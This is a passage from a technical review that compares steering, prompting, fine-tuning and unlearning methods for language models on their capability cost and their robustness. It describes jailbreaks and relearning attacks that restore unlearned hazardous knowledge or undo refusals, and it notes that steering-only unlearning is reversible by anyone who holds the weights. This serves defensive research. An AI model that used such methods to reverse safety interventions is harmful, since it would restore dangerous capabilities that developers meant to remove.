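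Safety under jailbreaks fell by 5 to 30 points for every method on every model. General ability mostly held steady, except that one method, a vector trained directly on the wanted answers, lowered Qwen's MMLU score by 29 points. Goyal and Daumé found that jailbreaks make the activations of harmful requests resemble those of harmless ones, so the vector makes the model more likely to answer both.

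The formula for the remaining share of the target effect would not have detected this, because these models still answered more harmless requests. An evaluator should therefore attack the behaviours that the intervention was meant to preserve as well as the one it was meant to change. The results cover each method at only one strength, so they don't show whether a weaker vector would have reduced safety less. However, the largest gains in compliance often came with the largest losses in safety.

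### Whether later fine-tuning undoes steering

Not everyone who undoes an intervention means to. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, built steering into the weights of five models and then trained them further on ordinary data. One aim was shorter answers. For each weight matrix *W* that writes to the residual stream, they used

*W*′ = *W* + *a dd*<sup>T</sup>*W*

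where *d* is the direction for brevity, with length 1, and *a* is the strength, chosen separately for each layer. The edit multiplies whatever the matrix already writes along *d* by 1 + *a*. With *a* = 0.5, an output of 2 along that direction becomes 3. Glass and colleagues chose strengths that shortened answers while keeping the KL divergence on ordinary prompts low.

They then fine-tuned each model for 1,024 steps on a general set of instructions and answers. The table gives the average answer length in tokens.

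| Model | Original | Steered | After fine-tuning | Effect left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82 | 53 | 53 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 170 | 85 | 70 | 118% |
| Llama 3 8B | 130 | 76 | 64 | 122% |
| Qwen3 14B | 31 | 17 | 27 | 29% |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 127 | 72 | 128 | −3% |

On average, 73 percent of the effect remained, but that figure describes none of the five models. The three Llama models kept all of the effect, and SOLAR lost all of it. Qwen's percentage is unstable because its answers were already so short that steering removed only 14 tokens.

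Fine-tuning may have shortened the answers by itself, which could explain the values above 100 percent. Glass and colleagues checked this for a second kind of training, reinforcement learning from human feedback. That training lowered the average length from 108 to 96 tokens in unsteered models, while steered models stayed at 59, so most of the brevity came from steering. They report no such check for ordinary fine-tuning. They also report no capability tests after either kind of training, so the answers may have become worse as well as shorter. The two kinds of training used different data and settings, so their results cannot be compared.

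The content of the later training data probably matters a great deal. Glass and colleagues also made an edit that removed refusals, and the same fine-tuning undid 69 percent of its effect on average, although only about 0.1 percent of the examples were refusals. In every run, at least 99 percent of the edit to the weights was still in place, even where the old behaviour had returned. A developer therefore can't confirm from the weights that an intervention still works, and has to test the model's behaviour again after each round of training.

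## What predicts robustness: capability loss, distance moved or where the edit lands

Attacking every finished model is slow and expensive, so a measurement that predicted the outcome would save a lot of work. Capability loss would be the most convenient predictor because every frontier already includes it. The comparison across methods by Che and colleagues gave little reason to trust it, but it may predict robustness better within a single method. The other two candidates are how far an intervention moved the weights and which weights it moved. Nearly all the evidence concerns unlearning.

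### Forgetting before and after the first damage

Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, followed 50 unlearning runs on Llama 3.1 8B, all aimed at WMDP's cybersecurity questions. In each run, they recorded the model's accuracy on these questions when its retain-set loss had risen by 0.1 percent, and then kept training. They then fine-tuned every model on other facts from the same subject until its accuracy stopped recovering.

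After an attack, accuracy recovered at most to its level when the loss had risen by 0.1 percent. Suppose a model's accuracy falls from 58 to 35 percent by that point, and then to 26 percent. By this rule, an attack may bring it back to 35 percent but not to 58.

The proposed reason is that much of what a model uses to recall one fact is also used to recall many others. Training can make "Paris" a less likely completion of "The capital of France is" either by removing the fact or by damaging what the model has learned about the word "capital". By Sondej and Yang's measure, an update that unlearned this sentence in a small Llama model also unlearned Madrid as the capital of Spain, 84 percent as strongly. An attacker who trains the model on other capitals repairs the shared part, and Paris returns even though the attacker never mentioned it. A rise in retain loss would indicate that shared parts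 have begun to break.

CIR is designed to leave the shared parts unchanged. It finds the principal components of the activations, the directions along which they vary most from text to text. It removes the first 24 of these from the activations and the first 36 from the gradients that reach each feed-forward block, then computes the weight change from what is left.

The 0.1 percent rule rests on narrow evidence. Sondej and Yang found the threshold by trial and error on the same 50 runs, all of which used variants of CIR on one model and one subject. A tiny capability loss doesn't indicate robustness by itself, since the unmodified model has no capability loss at all. With the same threshold as a stopping point, neither gradient difference nor circuit breakers lowered accuracy by more than 1 point.

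### RepSelect: avoiding the directions an attacker repairs

With a third author, the same researchers later developed a successor to CIR. Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, start from the gradient of the loss on the forget set, which is a matrix for each feed-forward layer. A singular value decomposition splits this matrix into directions *v*<sub>*i*</sub>, each with a singular value λ<sub>*i*</sub> that is large if much of the forget set shares the direction. The method then shrinks the activation *a* along the strongest directions:

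*a*′ = *a* − Σ (1 − λ<sub>min</sub>/λ<sub>*i*</sub>) ⟨*a*, *v*<sub>*i*</sub>⟩ *v*<sub>*i*</sub>

The sum runs over the top 512 directions by default, and λ<sub>min</sub> is the smallest singular value among them. With singular values of 10, 5 and 1, the three components keep 10, 20 and 100 percent of their size. RepSelect treats the output gradients the same way, then makes one update for the whole forget set. A developer can store this update and apply it at several strengths, so a strength sweep takes very little compute.

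An analysis of Llama 3.1 8B supports RepSelect's choice of directions. The 50 strongest directions in the activations on hazardous biology also carried 36 percent of the variation on the retain set. Sondej and colleagues simulated a relearning attack and analysed the part of its weight change that lay in a few hundred directions. Of that part, 34 percent fell in the top 50. The share was 33 to 41 percent for existing unlearning methods and about 6 percent for RepSelect, so more of the existing methods' change lay where an attacker's fine-tuning would reverse it.

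Each method ran until the KL divergence from the original model on Wikipedia text reached 0.01, so the comparison is at equal damage. The table gives the average probability that Llama 3.1 8B assigned to each token of the correct answers to questions about hazardous biology.

| Model | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 16.0% | 16.8% |
| NPO | 13.7% | 14.8% |
| RepSelect | 2.0% | 3.8% |

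RepSelect kept 87 percent of its target effect after the attack, and NPO kept 52 percent. Much of the difference in their post-attack results already existed before the attack, though, because NPO caused very little forgetting within the budget. RepSelect's headline result, a post-attack drop 4 to 40 times that of the best baseline across three models and five datasets, likewise reflects both greater initial forgetting and better retention.

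As the budget rose from 0.003 to 0.3, RepSelect's answer probability after the attack fell from 7.7 to 0.5 percent, while every baseline stayed above 11.0 percent. RepSelect at its tightest budget therefore beat every baseline, even at a budget 100 times looser, which could not happen if the amount of damage decided robustness. RepSelect without the shrinking step also failed to unlearn within the standard budget.

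The evidence is weaker for tendencies than for knowledge. After an attack on models that had unlearned abusive answers about animals, the probability of each token in such an answer was only about 13 percent lower than in the original model. Sondej and colleagues point out that this reduction compounds, so a 50-token answer keeps about 0.1 percent of its original probability (0.87<sup>50</sup>). But that figure is for one particular answer, and an attacker would accept any of many other abusive answers.

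### Whether the two results conflict

RepSelect's result appears to conflict with the 0.1 percent rule. Under that rule, an attack should be able to undo the extra forgetting that a looser budget allows, but RepSelect's forgetting after the attack kept improving as the budget loosened.

The two papers measure damage differently, but their measures can be put on one scale. On text sampled from the original model, the expected rise in loss per token equals the KL divergence. If the original loss were 2, a 0.1 percent rise would be 0.002, below the tightest RepSelect budget of 0.003. The conversion is only rough, because the model did not generate the Wikipedia text and Sondej and Yang used a different retain set. Still, it suggests that the whole RepSelect sweep lies past the point where further forgetting should stop lasting.

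Part of the improvement came from general damage. RepSelect lowered the model's MMLU score from 71.3 percent to 61.4 percent at a budget of 0.1 and to 49.4 percent at 0.3, a loss of about half its original margin over guessing. A model this damaged may give low probability to correct answers on any subject. The baselines scored 68 to 72 percent on MMLU even at the loosest budget, so equal KL divergence did not mean equal capability loss.

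However, general damage can't explain the improvement at tighter budgets, because RepSelect's MMLU score stayed between 68.7 and 70.4 percent up to a budget of 0.03. As the budget rose from 0.003 to 0.01, the answer probability after the attack fell from 7.7 percent to about the 3.8 percent in the table above. The 0.1 percent threshold therefore looks specific to the CIR runs.

The explanation behind the rule is better supported than the number. Sondej and colleagues also found that longer runs produced more forgetting before an attack but were less robust to it, so later updates seem to be less durable. If retain loss rises early, an evaluator has good reason to attack an earlier checkpoint as well as the final one, whose extra forgetting may not last.

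The recommended version of RepSelect also shows that capability loss and the location of the edit are hard to separate. It takes its directions from the retain set instead of the forget set and divides by λ<sub>*i*</sub>² instead of λ<sub>*i*</sub>. Sondej and colleagues derive this rule by finding the update that causes the most forgetting for a given change in behaviour on retain data. The rule is designed purely to limit side effects, yet it produces nearly the same edit as a method designed to resist relearning.

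### Distance moved in weight space

A relearning attack has to move the weights back to a state in which the model has the knowledge, so it might need more training if unlearning moved the weights further. *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) linked robustness to this distance, which is usually measured as ‖θ<sub>u</sub> − θ<sub>0</sub>‖, the norm of the change in the weights.

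Unlearning does seem fragile when the weights move very little, since Qian and colleagues could undo some gentle unlearning just by rounding the weights. But distance doesn't show which weights moved. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) added random noise to the feed-forward weights of Qwen2.5 14B. This moved the model a distance of 404, compared with 443 for a pruning method they had designed for robustness. The noisy model still answered 56.2 percent of WMDP's cybersecurity questions correctly, down from 58.3 percent originally. Attacks didn't raise its accuracy, but only because it had forgotten almost nothing.

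A fair test of distance leaves out such models. Chen and colleagues tested 30 working versions of Llama 3.2 1B and 3B that had unlearned fictitious authors from the TOFU benchmark through one of five methods. They fine-tuned each model on both the forget set and the retain set, then measured recovery as the rise in extraction strength, which is the share of an answer that the model can complete word for word. If distance predicted robustness well, its rank correlation with this rise would be strongly negative. The correlation was −0.36, and −0.10 without the six models made with Chen and colleagues' own method.

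Even the −0.36 is weak evidence about distance itself. The fine-tuning methods moved the weights by at most 3.1 and the pruning methods by 111 to 192, so the figure mostly reflects the difference between pruning and fine-tuning.

Working with image models, Siddiqui and colleagues measured both the distance between the original and unlearned weights and the height of any loss barrier on the straight line between them. Chen and colleagues measured the barrier on TOFU and found that it was zero for all 42 models made by fine-tuning or by their own pruning method, so it could not be used to rank them.

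Models that lie close together in weight space can also behave differently. In *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, Cheng and Amiri (2026) joined two models unlearned with RMU by a smooth curve through weight space and tested models along it. Scores for forgetting and retention on the MUSE news articles hardly changed, but a score for privacy leakage swung between −100 and +100. This experiment did not test relearning, but it shows that a model's place on the frontier and its neighbours in weight space are not enough to predict what an attacker could extract from it.

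### Scoring where an edit lands

Chen and colleagues propose the forget-retain alignment gap (FRAG) as a better predictor. It needs no attack, only the two sets of weights and a few hundred calibration texts. Let *W*<sub>*ij*</sub> be a weight of the original model that multiplies input *j*, and let *f*<sub>*j*</sub> and *r*<sub>*j*</sub> be the typical size of that input on the forget set and the retain set. Each weight gets two importance scores:

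*F*<sub>*ij*</sub> = |*W*<sub>*ij*</sub>| *f*<sub>*j*</sub> / *r*<sub>*j*</sub>

*R*<sub>*ij*</sub> = |*W*<sub>*ij*</sub>| *r*<sub>*j*</sub> / *f*<sub>*j*</sub>

Each denominator also includes a small constant, omitted here. If *D* holds the squared change in every weight, then

FRAG = cos(*F*, *D*) − cos(*R*, *D*)

Take two weights of size 1. The first has inputs of 4 on the forget set and 1 on the retain set, and the second has inputs of 1 and 4, so *F* is (4, 0.25) and *R* is (0.25, 4). Changing only the first weight by 1 gives a FRAG of 0.94 and a distance of 1. Changing both weights by 1 gives a FRAG of 0 and a distance of 1.41. The second edit therefore ranks higher by distance but lower by FRAG.

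The score is based on the fact that a weight's gradient is proportional to its input. If the input is close to zero on the attacker's text, fine-tuning on that text can hardly change the weight, so an edit to that weight persists. The argument is weaker when the attacker also has text from the forget set, which activates those inputs again.

Chen and colleagues nevertheless tested FRAG against that stronger attack on the same 30 models. They report a correlation of −0.78 between FRAG scores and recovery, or −0.74 excluding their own method. Scoring a 1-billion-parameter model with FRAG took 25 seconds, while the shortest attack took about half an hour.

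Recalculating the correlations from the published scores for individual models reproduces the −0.10 for distance exactly, but gives about −0.3 for FRAG, where the paper reports −0.74. Rounding creates ties in the scores, but no way of breaking them makes the FRAG correlation stronger than −0.4. FRAG still correlates more strongly than distance on these scores, though by much less than the paper reports.

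The averages by method show where it fails. FRP is a pruning method by Chen and colleagues, and selective pruning is an earlier method by Pochinkov and Schoots. FRAG is multiplied by 100.

| Method | FRAG, 1B model | Rise in extraction strength, 1B | FRAG, 3B model | Rise in extraction strength, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.000 | 0.21 | 0.002 | 0.20 |
| Gradient difference | 0.003 | 0.32 | 0.005 | 0.36 |
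| RMU | 0.004 | 0.64 | 0.007 | 0.70 |
| Selective pruning | 0.393 | 0.11 | 0.941 | 0.26 |
| FRP | 3.159 | 0.05 | 3.538 | 0.08 |

FRAG separates the two pruning methods from the three fine-tuning methods, which spread small changes over many weights. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that FRAG ranks the fine-tuning methods only coarsely. In these averages it ranks them backwards on both models, giving the highest score to RMU, which recovered the most. It is therefore not a reliable way to choose between two fine-tuned models.

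### What pruning by this principle costs

FRP prunes the weights that matter most for the forget set and least for the retain set. On WMDP's cybersecurity questions, Chen and colleagues attacked three versions of Qwen2.5 14B by fine-tuning them on retain data.

| Method | Hazardous accuracy before the attack | After the attack | MMLU before the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 58.3% | 58.1% | 78.8% |
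| RMU | 47.9% | 55.2% | 78.2% |
| Selective pruning | 51.5% | 51.3% | 76.4% |
| FRP | 42.9% | 41.7% | 66.8% |

The attack reversed none of FRP's forgetting, but FRP lowered the model's MMLU score by 12 points, more than most loss budgets would allow. FRP also removed less than half of the model's margin over guessing on the hazardous questions. Because the robustness came with a heavy capability loss, the comparison doesn't show that the placement of the edit was responsible.

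A better-controlled comparison on TOFU varied the strength of both RMU and FRP, then compared models with about the same utility, measured on retained material. At a utility of around 0.52, the attack raised extraction strength by 0.28 to 0.49 for RMU and by 0.09 to 0.16 for FRP, depending on the size of the forget set. Capability loss can't explain that gap, since it was about the same for both methods. But FRP mostly delayed recovery. After ten passes through the attack data, extraction strength reached 0.75 for FRP, 0.82 for NPO and almost 1 for RMU.

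### Equal forgetting, equal damage, different robustness

The cleanest test would compare two models with equal forgetting and equal capability loss that differ only in where the edit landed. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this.

They tracked how Llama's activations moved along each principal component during unlearning and relearning. Unlearning mostly changed the first few components, and relearning often reversed more than 90 percent of those changes, but much less of the changes in minor components. In a simplified model of training, they derive the share of a change that an attack of *T* steps reverses along a component with variance σ²:

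share reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−*c*σ²*T*)

where *c* is a constant. If *cT* is 3, the attack reverses 95 percent of the change along a component with a variance of 1, but only 3 percent along one with a variance of 0.01. Reversing 95 percent of the latter would take 100 times as many steps.

Xiao and colleagues' method, minor-component unlearning, removes the average activation and the leading components before computing the unlearning loss, so the loss acts on the minor components. CIR filters the weight update instead, and the two methods can be combined. Xiao and colleagues saved checkpoints while training with CIR alone and with both methods, attacked every checkpoint, and then compared those with nearly the same accuracy on the hazardous questions. The unmodified model scored 57.6 percent on cybersecurity and 64.0 percent on biology.

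| Subject and method | Accuracy before the attack | After the attack | Target effect left | Change in loss on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, CIR | 23.6% | 38.9% | 55% | +0.01% |
| Cybersecurity, both | 23.9% | 32.6% | 74% | −0.09% |
| Biology, CIR | 23.2% | 29.6% | 84% | +0.07% |
| Biology, both | 22.8% | 25.4% | 94% | +0.05% |

The two cybersecurity models would be at almost the same point on a frontier with these two axes, but much less of the forgotten knowledge came back in one than in the other. The table also counts against the 0.1 percent rule, because knowledge came back in all four models even though none had lost that much on Wikipedia text. The rule may still hold for loss on the retain set, which consists of biology or computing text and would reveal damage to related knowledge sooner.

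The models trained with both methods took more steps to reach this accuracy (208 and 231, compared with 96 and 154 for CIR alone), and slower unlearning might itself be more durable. A separate control partly addresses this. When Xiao and colleagues removed the leading directions from the activations, accuracy on cybersecurity after the attack was 31.6 percent. When they removed 32 random directions instead, it was 37.6 percent, about the same as with CIR alone, so the benefit depends on which directions are removed.

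On cybersecurity, avoiding the leading directions in the loss without CIR lowered RMU's accuracy after the attack only from 54.6 to 53.9 percent. Sharpness-aware training, which looks for weights at which small changes make little difference to the forgetting, can also be combined with CIR. The combination brought accuracy after the attack down to 28.5 percent on cybersecurity, better than minor-component unlearning, but only to 31.4 percent on biology, where minor-component unlearning reached 26.4 percent.

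Of the three candidate predictors of robustness, the location of the edit has the best support, but mainly as a principle for designing methods. FRAG is the only attempt covered here to score a finished model by edit location, and it fails on the fine-tuning methods that most developers use. Evaluators still have to attack an unlearned model to find out whether it is robust.

### Buying robustness with compute or data

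*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* shows that tests of a model's ordinary outputs aren't enough to predict robustness. The researchers trained one small model on English and Korean text and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English model's outputs in both languages until the two agreed almost perfectly. Any frontier would have put both models at the same point, but when the researchers fine-tuned them on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster.

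A third model started from random weights and learned to copy the same outputs, a method called distillation. It then learned Korean about as slowly as the model that had never seen any. Distillation passed on the behaviour but not the hidden ability, which stayed in the old weights.

A developer can therefore unlearn first and then distil the result into a new model. This is nearly as expensive as training from scratch, so the researchers also developed a cheaper version called UNDO, which only partly damages the unlearned model's weights before distilling:

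θ′ = (1 − α)θ + αβ*N*

Here θ are the weights after unlearning, *N* is random noise, and α and β set the amount of damage. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, each weight shrinks to 40 percent of its value and gains noise scaled by 0.06. The damaged model then learns from the outputs of the undamaged one until it has regained 95 percent of its performance on the retain set.

Raising α made the model more robust but lengthened the repair, and for Korean this trade-off was roughly linear. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80 percent of the compute. It needed labels for only 0.01 percent of the training data. If a developer already plans to distil a large model into a smaller one, unlearning beforehand takes little extra compute.

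UNDO's trade-off was less favourable on a real model, Gemma 2 2B. It made the model more resistant to relearning on WMDP but lowered its MMLU score by 4.88 percent on average, and other methods offered a similar balance of robustness and capability. The researchers suspect that the distillation used to repair the model was too short, since it used only 0.015 percent as much text as the original training. If they are right, developers without enough compute for a longer repair will lose more capability.

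Filtering the training data avoids the problem of hidden knowledge, because the model never learns the material. The UNDO experiments used a filtered model as their standard of robustness, and the earlier study that left medical text out of training also found filtering more robust than RMU. But a developer has to choose the filter before training begins, and a person or program has to label the whole corpus. A strict filter will also discard harmless text on related subjects, such as ordinary virology. The filter's strictness is therefore a form of intervention strength, and a developer would have to train a new model for every point on its frontier.

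## Comparing the techniques at equal capability loss and reporting the result

A fair comparison between two techniques needs the same target, tests and model, and similar tuning effort for both. The evaluator then holds one axis fixed and compares the techniques on the other.

### Fixing the loss or fixing the effect

Developers whose product has to stay useful can fix the loss budget and see which technique has the larger effect within it. When there is a firm safety requirement, such as bringing accuracy on hazardous questions close to chance, it makes more sense to fix the effect and see which technique reduces capability less.

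Which technique performs better can depend on the level of capability loss at which they are compared. In this invented example, steering and fine-tuning are both used to reduce the share of harmful requests that a model answers.

| Capability loss | Fall in harmful answers, steering | Fall in harmful answers, fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 15 points | 5 points |
| 3 points | 30 points | 25 points |
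| 5 points | 36 points | 45 points |
| 10 points | 38 points | 60 points |

Steering produces the larger fall when the allowed capability loss is 1 or 3 points, and fine-tuning does when it is 5 or 10. If the developer requires a fall of 30 points, steering achieves it at a capability loss of 3 points and fine-tuning at a loss of 5. Only fine-tuning achieves a fall of 45 points. A study that tested each technique at one strength could have found either one better.

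For unlearning, *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* (2024) proposes a way to match the loss without new training runs, which is to mix the weights from before and after unlearning:

θ<sub>*a*</sub> = (1 − *a*)θ<sub>0</sub> + *a*θ<sub>u</sub>

The mixture is the original model at *a* = 0 and the fully unlearned model at *a* = 1. The evaluator lowers *a* until all methods perform equally well on retained material, then compares how much each has forgotten. *GRU* applied this procedure at 85, 90 and 95 percent of the original utility, and its adjustment to the forgetting gradient improved both gradient ascent and NPO at all three levels. The mixture may not be the best model a method could reach at that capability loss, since a shorter training run might do better. Its weights have also changed less than those of the fully unlearned model, so the evaluator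 has to attack the mixture itself.

Comparing methods at equal capability loss isn't enough if some of them have barely affected what they were meant to change. In *CALIBURN* (2026), three methods for unlearning hazardous biology left Zephyr 7B with nearly equal utility scores, between 57.2 and 57.7. RMU lowered accuracy on the hazardous questions to 31.9 percent. Gradient ascent and NPO, each with a KL penalty on the retain set, left it at about 63 percent, roughly where the model started. The study allowed utility to fall by 15 percent, but these two methods had lowered it very little. The comparison shows that RMU was better at those settings, but not how much the other two could have unlearned at settings that used more of the allowed loss.

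*Beyond Single-Value Metrics* (2025) has a design better suited to drawing curves. It runs eight unlearning methods, including RMU, on one cybersecurity target and divides each training run into four equal steps. It also scores neighbouring knowledge, general knowledge and fluency separately.

### Steering, prompting and fine-tuning on two Gemma models

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* introduced the SteerScope test suite in October 2026. The suite covers 23 methods on the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. Most steer activations, and the rest are two kinds of prompt, full fine-tuning, and LoRA, which trains a small addition to some of the weights.

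SteerScope takes its target from AxBench, bringing a given concept into the model's answers, and grades it on the same scale from 0 to 2. It uses 500 concepts, with 72 pairs of training responses for each. Eleven measures cover side effects:

- relevance to the instruction, fluency and obedience to explicit demands
- general knowledge, language understanding and mathematics
- truthfulness and two kinds of social bias
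- compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones

The study divides the loss on each measure by the width of that measure's scale and averages the eleven results. An average of 0.12 means that the mean loss was 12 percent of a measure's scale, though a few measures may account for most of it.

Nearly all the steering methods ran at 14 strengths, while the prompts, LoRA and full fine-tuning had one setting each. No steering method made either model express the concept more strongly than the main prompt did without also causing a larger average side effect. One of the strongest steering methods, A-PSR, learns a direction for every layer and a gate that sets the size of the push for each token. At its selected strength, it raised the concept grade by 1.30 points on the larger model, with an average side effect of 0.12, and by 1.20 points on the smaller model, with an average side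 effect of 0.11.

Neither prompting nor A-PSR dominates the other, because A-PSR had more effect but also did more damage. A developer who can tolerate more capability loss could reasonably choose A-PSR. It also scores higher than prompting on AxBench's composite, which counts only relevance and fluency as side effects.

The study drew a million random sets of weights to check whether the result depended on weighting all eleven measures equally. When every set was equally likely, in 99.8 percent of draws for the smaller model and 99.9 percent for the larger, no competing setting beat the main prompt on both axes. These figures fell to 88.6 and 92.1 percent when the draws put most of the weight on a few measures, so a developer who cares about only one or two side effects may find a method that beats prompting. The check varies only the weights and doesn't measure the effect of noise in the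 scores.

However, steering can produce larger effects than the main prompt, and its strength is adjustable. Methods that learn the intervention by training generally had better tradeoff curves than those that compute it from average activations. Some weak settings improved other abilities. On the smaller model, reversing the steering direction removed several MMLU gains or turned them into losses, so those gains came from the concept being steered and not just from disturbing the activations.

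### Side effects in other languages

SteerScope then fixed one strength per method and tested 50 concepts in English, Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The table gives the results for the 9-billion-parameter model as changes on the 0-to-2 scales. A language model wrote a separate main prompt for each concept. The blunt prompt is a fixed one-sentence instruction to include the concept even if the answer then makes no sense.

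| Method | Concept gain, English | Relevance lost, English | Concept gain, other languages | Relevance lost, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main prompt | 1.08 | 0.04 | 1.08 | 0.08 |
| Blunt prompt | 1.45 | 0.51 | 1.46 | 0.70 |
| A-PSR | 1.41 | 0.20 | 1.42 | 0.27 |
| LoRA | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| Full fine-tuning (15 concepts) | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Plain steering vector | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.67 |

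The effect mostly carried over to the other languages, but usually with more capability loss. Among methods with a large enough gain in English to compare, relevance fell more in the other languages than in English for 11 of 13 on the smaller model and 14 of 15 on the larger. Fluency fell more for 9 of 13 and 10 of 15. A strength that stays within the loss budget in English can therefore exceed it in another language.

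A prompt's wording also acts as a kind of intervention strength. The blunt prompt had a much larger effect than the main one and reduced relevance far more. A-PSR came close to the blunt prompt's effect in English with less than half the loss of relevance, though it lost 0.10 points of fluency and the blunt prompt lost none. A fair prompting baseline should include several wordings, just as a steering sweep includes several coefficients.

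But A-PSR needs training data. With 24 labelled examples per concept instead of 144, it raised the AxBench composite on the larger model by 0.91 points, compared with 1.06 for the main prompt.

All methods that steer a single layer used layer 20, which is about three quarters of the way through the smaller model but only halfway through the larger one. Some of them might have worked better at another layer. The targets also favour prompting, because a topic is easy to request in a prompt. The results may not carry over to jailbreaks, where the user works against the instruction.

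### Why an earlier survey favoured representation methods

The 2025 survey by Wehner and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion. It uses "representation engineering" in the broad sense that includes steering. Representation engineering had the larger effect in 72 percent of the 25 papers that compared it with fine-tuning, and in 75 percent of the 24 papers that compared it with prompting. The survey's table has slightly different totals. It lists 26 comparisons with fine-tuning (18 wins for representation engineering, 3 ties and 5 losses) and 25 with prompting (18 wins and 7 losses).

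The survey's finding on fine-tuning doesn't contradict SteerScope, whose main result concerns prompting. In the table above, A-PSR has a much larger effect than LoRA in English at almost the same loss of relevance. Their losses of fluency were also nearly equal. With only one LoRA setting, this is weak evidence, but it agrees with the survey. The survey and SteerScope do disagree about prompting.

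This is partly because, as Wehner and colleagues warn, most of the comparisons come from papers about representation methods, whose authors have more reason to tune their own method than the baseline. The survey's comparisons are also based on size of effect, regardless of capability loss, so a method can win just by being applied more strongly. Only 11 of the comparisons with fine-tuning and 7 of those with prompting could be scored on how well the model kept its general abilities. The representation method did better on this measure in 8 of the 11 and 4 of the 7.

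Counting papers also gives a small experiment the same weight as a large one. AxBench, which tested many methods under one protocol and found prompting better, counts as only one paper. For targets like mentioning a topic, SteerScope is better evidence than the survey because it tested every method the same way and measured far more side effects. The survey covers a wider range of targets, but its comparisons are too uneven to show which technique is better at a given capability loss.

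Developers don't always have to choose a single technique. All four papers in the survey that combined a representation method with another technique found the combination more effective than either alone.

### Prompts, steering and adapters against jailbreaks

Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional Adapters*, compared several of these techniques on resistance to jailbreaks. They had Claude write roughly 18,000 documents that illustrate Anthropic's constitution, which states the values Claude should follow. A second set of similar size illustrates a handbook on careful work that doesn't cover values. They trained one LoRA on each set and subtracted the second from the first to remove changes in style that both sets cause. The developer can add the resulting adapter to the model at any strength. A second version uses gated steering vectors, trained and subtracted in the same way. The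 documents contain no harmful requests, so this isn't refusal training.

The table shows changes in percentage points for Qwen3.5-4B, with the adapter results averaged over three training runs. In multi-turn attacks, the attacker works towards the harmful request over a whole conversation. These attacks succeeded against the original model 97 percent of the time.

| Intervention | Fall in multi-turn attack success | Rise in refusals on XSTest | Loss in coding | Loss in tool use |
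|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety prompt | 4 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Plain refusal steering | 8 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| LoRA adapter | 30 | 19 | 21 | 14 |
| Gated steering adapter | 30 | 21 | 8 | 13 |

Lowet and Kurzeja also tested several strengths and plotted jailbreak defence against compliance with harmless requests, averaged over XSTest and OR-Bench. On multi-turn attacks, the LoRA adapter dominated refusal steering at every strength they tried. The plot omits coding and tool use. The adapter lowered the coding score by 21 points, from 46 percent to 25 percent, while refusal steering lowered it by 2 points. If capability loss is measured by coding score, neither method dominates the other at these settings, and a limit of 5 points would exclude both adapters.

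Lowet and Kurzeja also found that a safety prompt can weaken in long contexts, which short tests can't reveal. When they put long passages from a book between the prompt and one type of jailbreak, the prompt's protection faded until the model did worse than one with no safety prompt. Refusal steering and the adapters kept working, probably because they act at every token. This result is a stronger argument for steering in long conversations than anything in SteerScope.

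### Gated steering against unlearning

*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (Turani, Parraga et al., 2026) compares steering with unlearning methods that change the weights. Its steering method, GUARD-IT, groups the forget set by topic and computes a direction for each group. A small separate model compares each question with the groups. If a group is similar enough, GUARD-IT rotates the main model's activations away from that group's direction. Otherwise, the main model runs unchanged.

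These results are for Llama 3.2 1B on the TOFU task of forgetting 10 fictitious authors. All scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. SatImp and WGA are unlearning methods that reweight the training loss.

| Method | Utility | Forgetting | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the authors | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.92 |
| NPO | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.91 |
| SatImp | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| WGA | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
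| RMU | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| CAST (conditional steering) | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| GUARD-IT | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Same gate, refusal prompt | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.88 |

The model's utility before unlearning was 0.60. If it can lose at most 0.03, the serious candidates are GUARD-IT, SatImp and WGA, and none of them dominates another once fluency is included. On the two larger Llama models, UNDIAL, a weight-changing method, had a higher harmonic mean of utility and forgetting than GUARD-IT at similar fluency. But UNDIAL was less reliable and produced almost no forgetting in one of the smaller tasks.

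For the last row, Turani and colleagues separated the effects of the gate and the rotation by keeping the gate but replacing the rotation with an instruction to refuse. Utility stayed the same, so the gate protects it. Forgetting dropped to 0.14, because that score depends on the probability of the correct answer, which the instruction barely changed. The gap between the instruction and GUARD-IT was narrower in the text the model wrote, where word overlap with the correct answers was 0.72 with the instruction and 0.56 with GUARD-IT.

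On WMDP's cybersecurity questions, GUARD-IT lowered the accuracy of Zephyr 7B to 26.5 percent, with an MMLU score of 58.1 percent. The RMU model that Turani and colleagues used for comparison scored 28.2 and 57.5 percent, so steering did better on both measures. But the RMU model in *CALIBURN* scored 26.9 and 57.8 percent, which would shrink both margins to less than half a point. Much of the reported improvement therefore depends on which RMU model is used, and it is fair to conclude that the methods are about level on these tests.

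The techniques differ in robustness. GUARD-IT leaves the knowledge in the weights, so anyone who has the weights can recover the original model by running it without the stored directions. Turani and colleagues intend GUARD-IT only for models whose weights stay private.

### Pairs without a direct comparison

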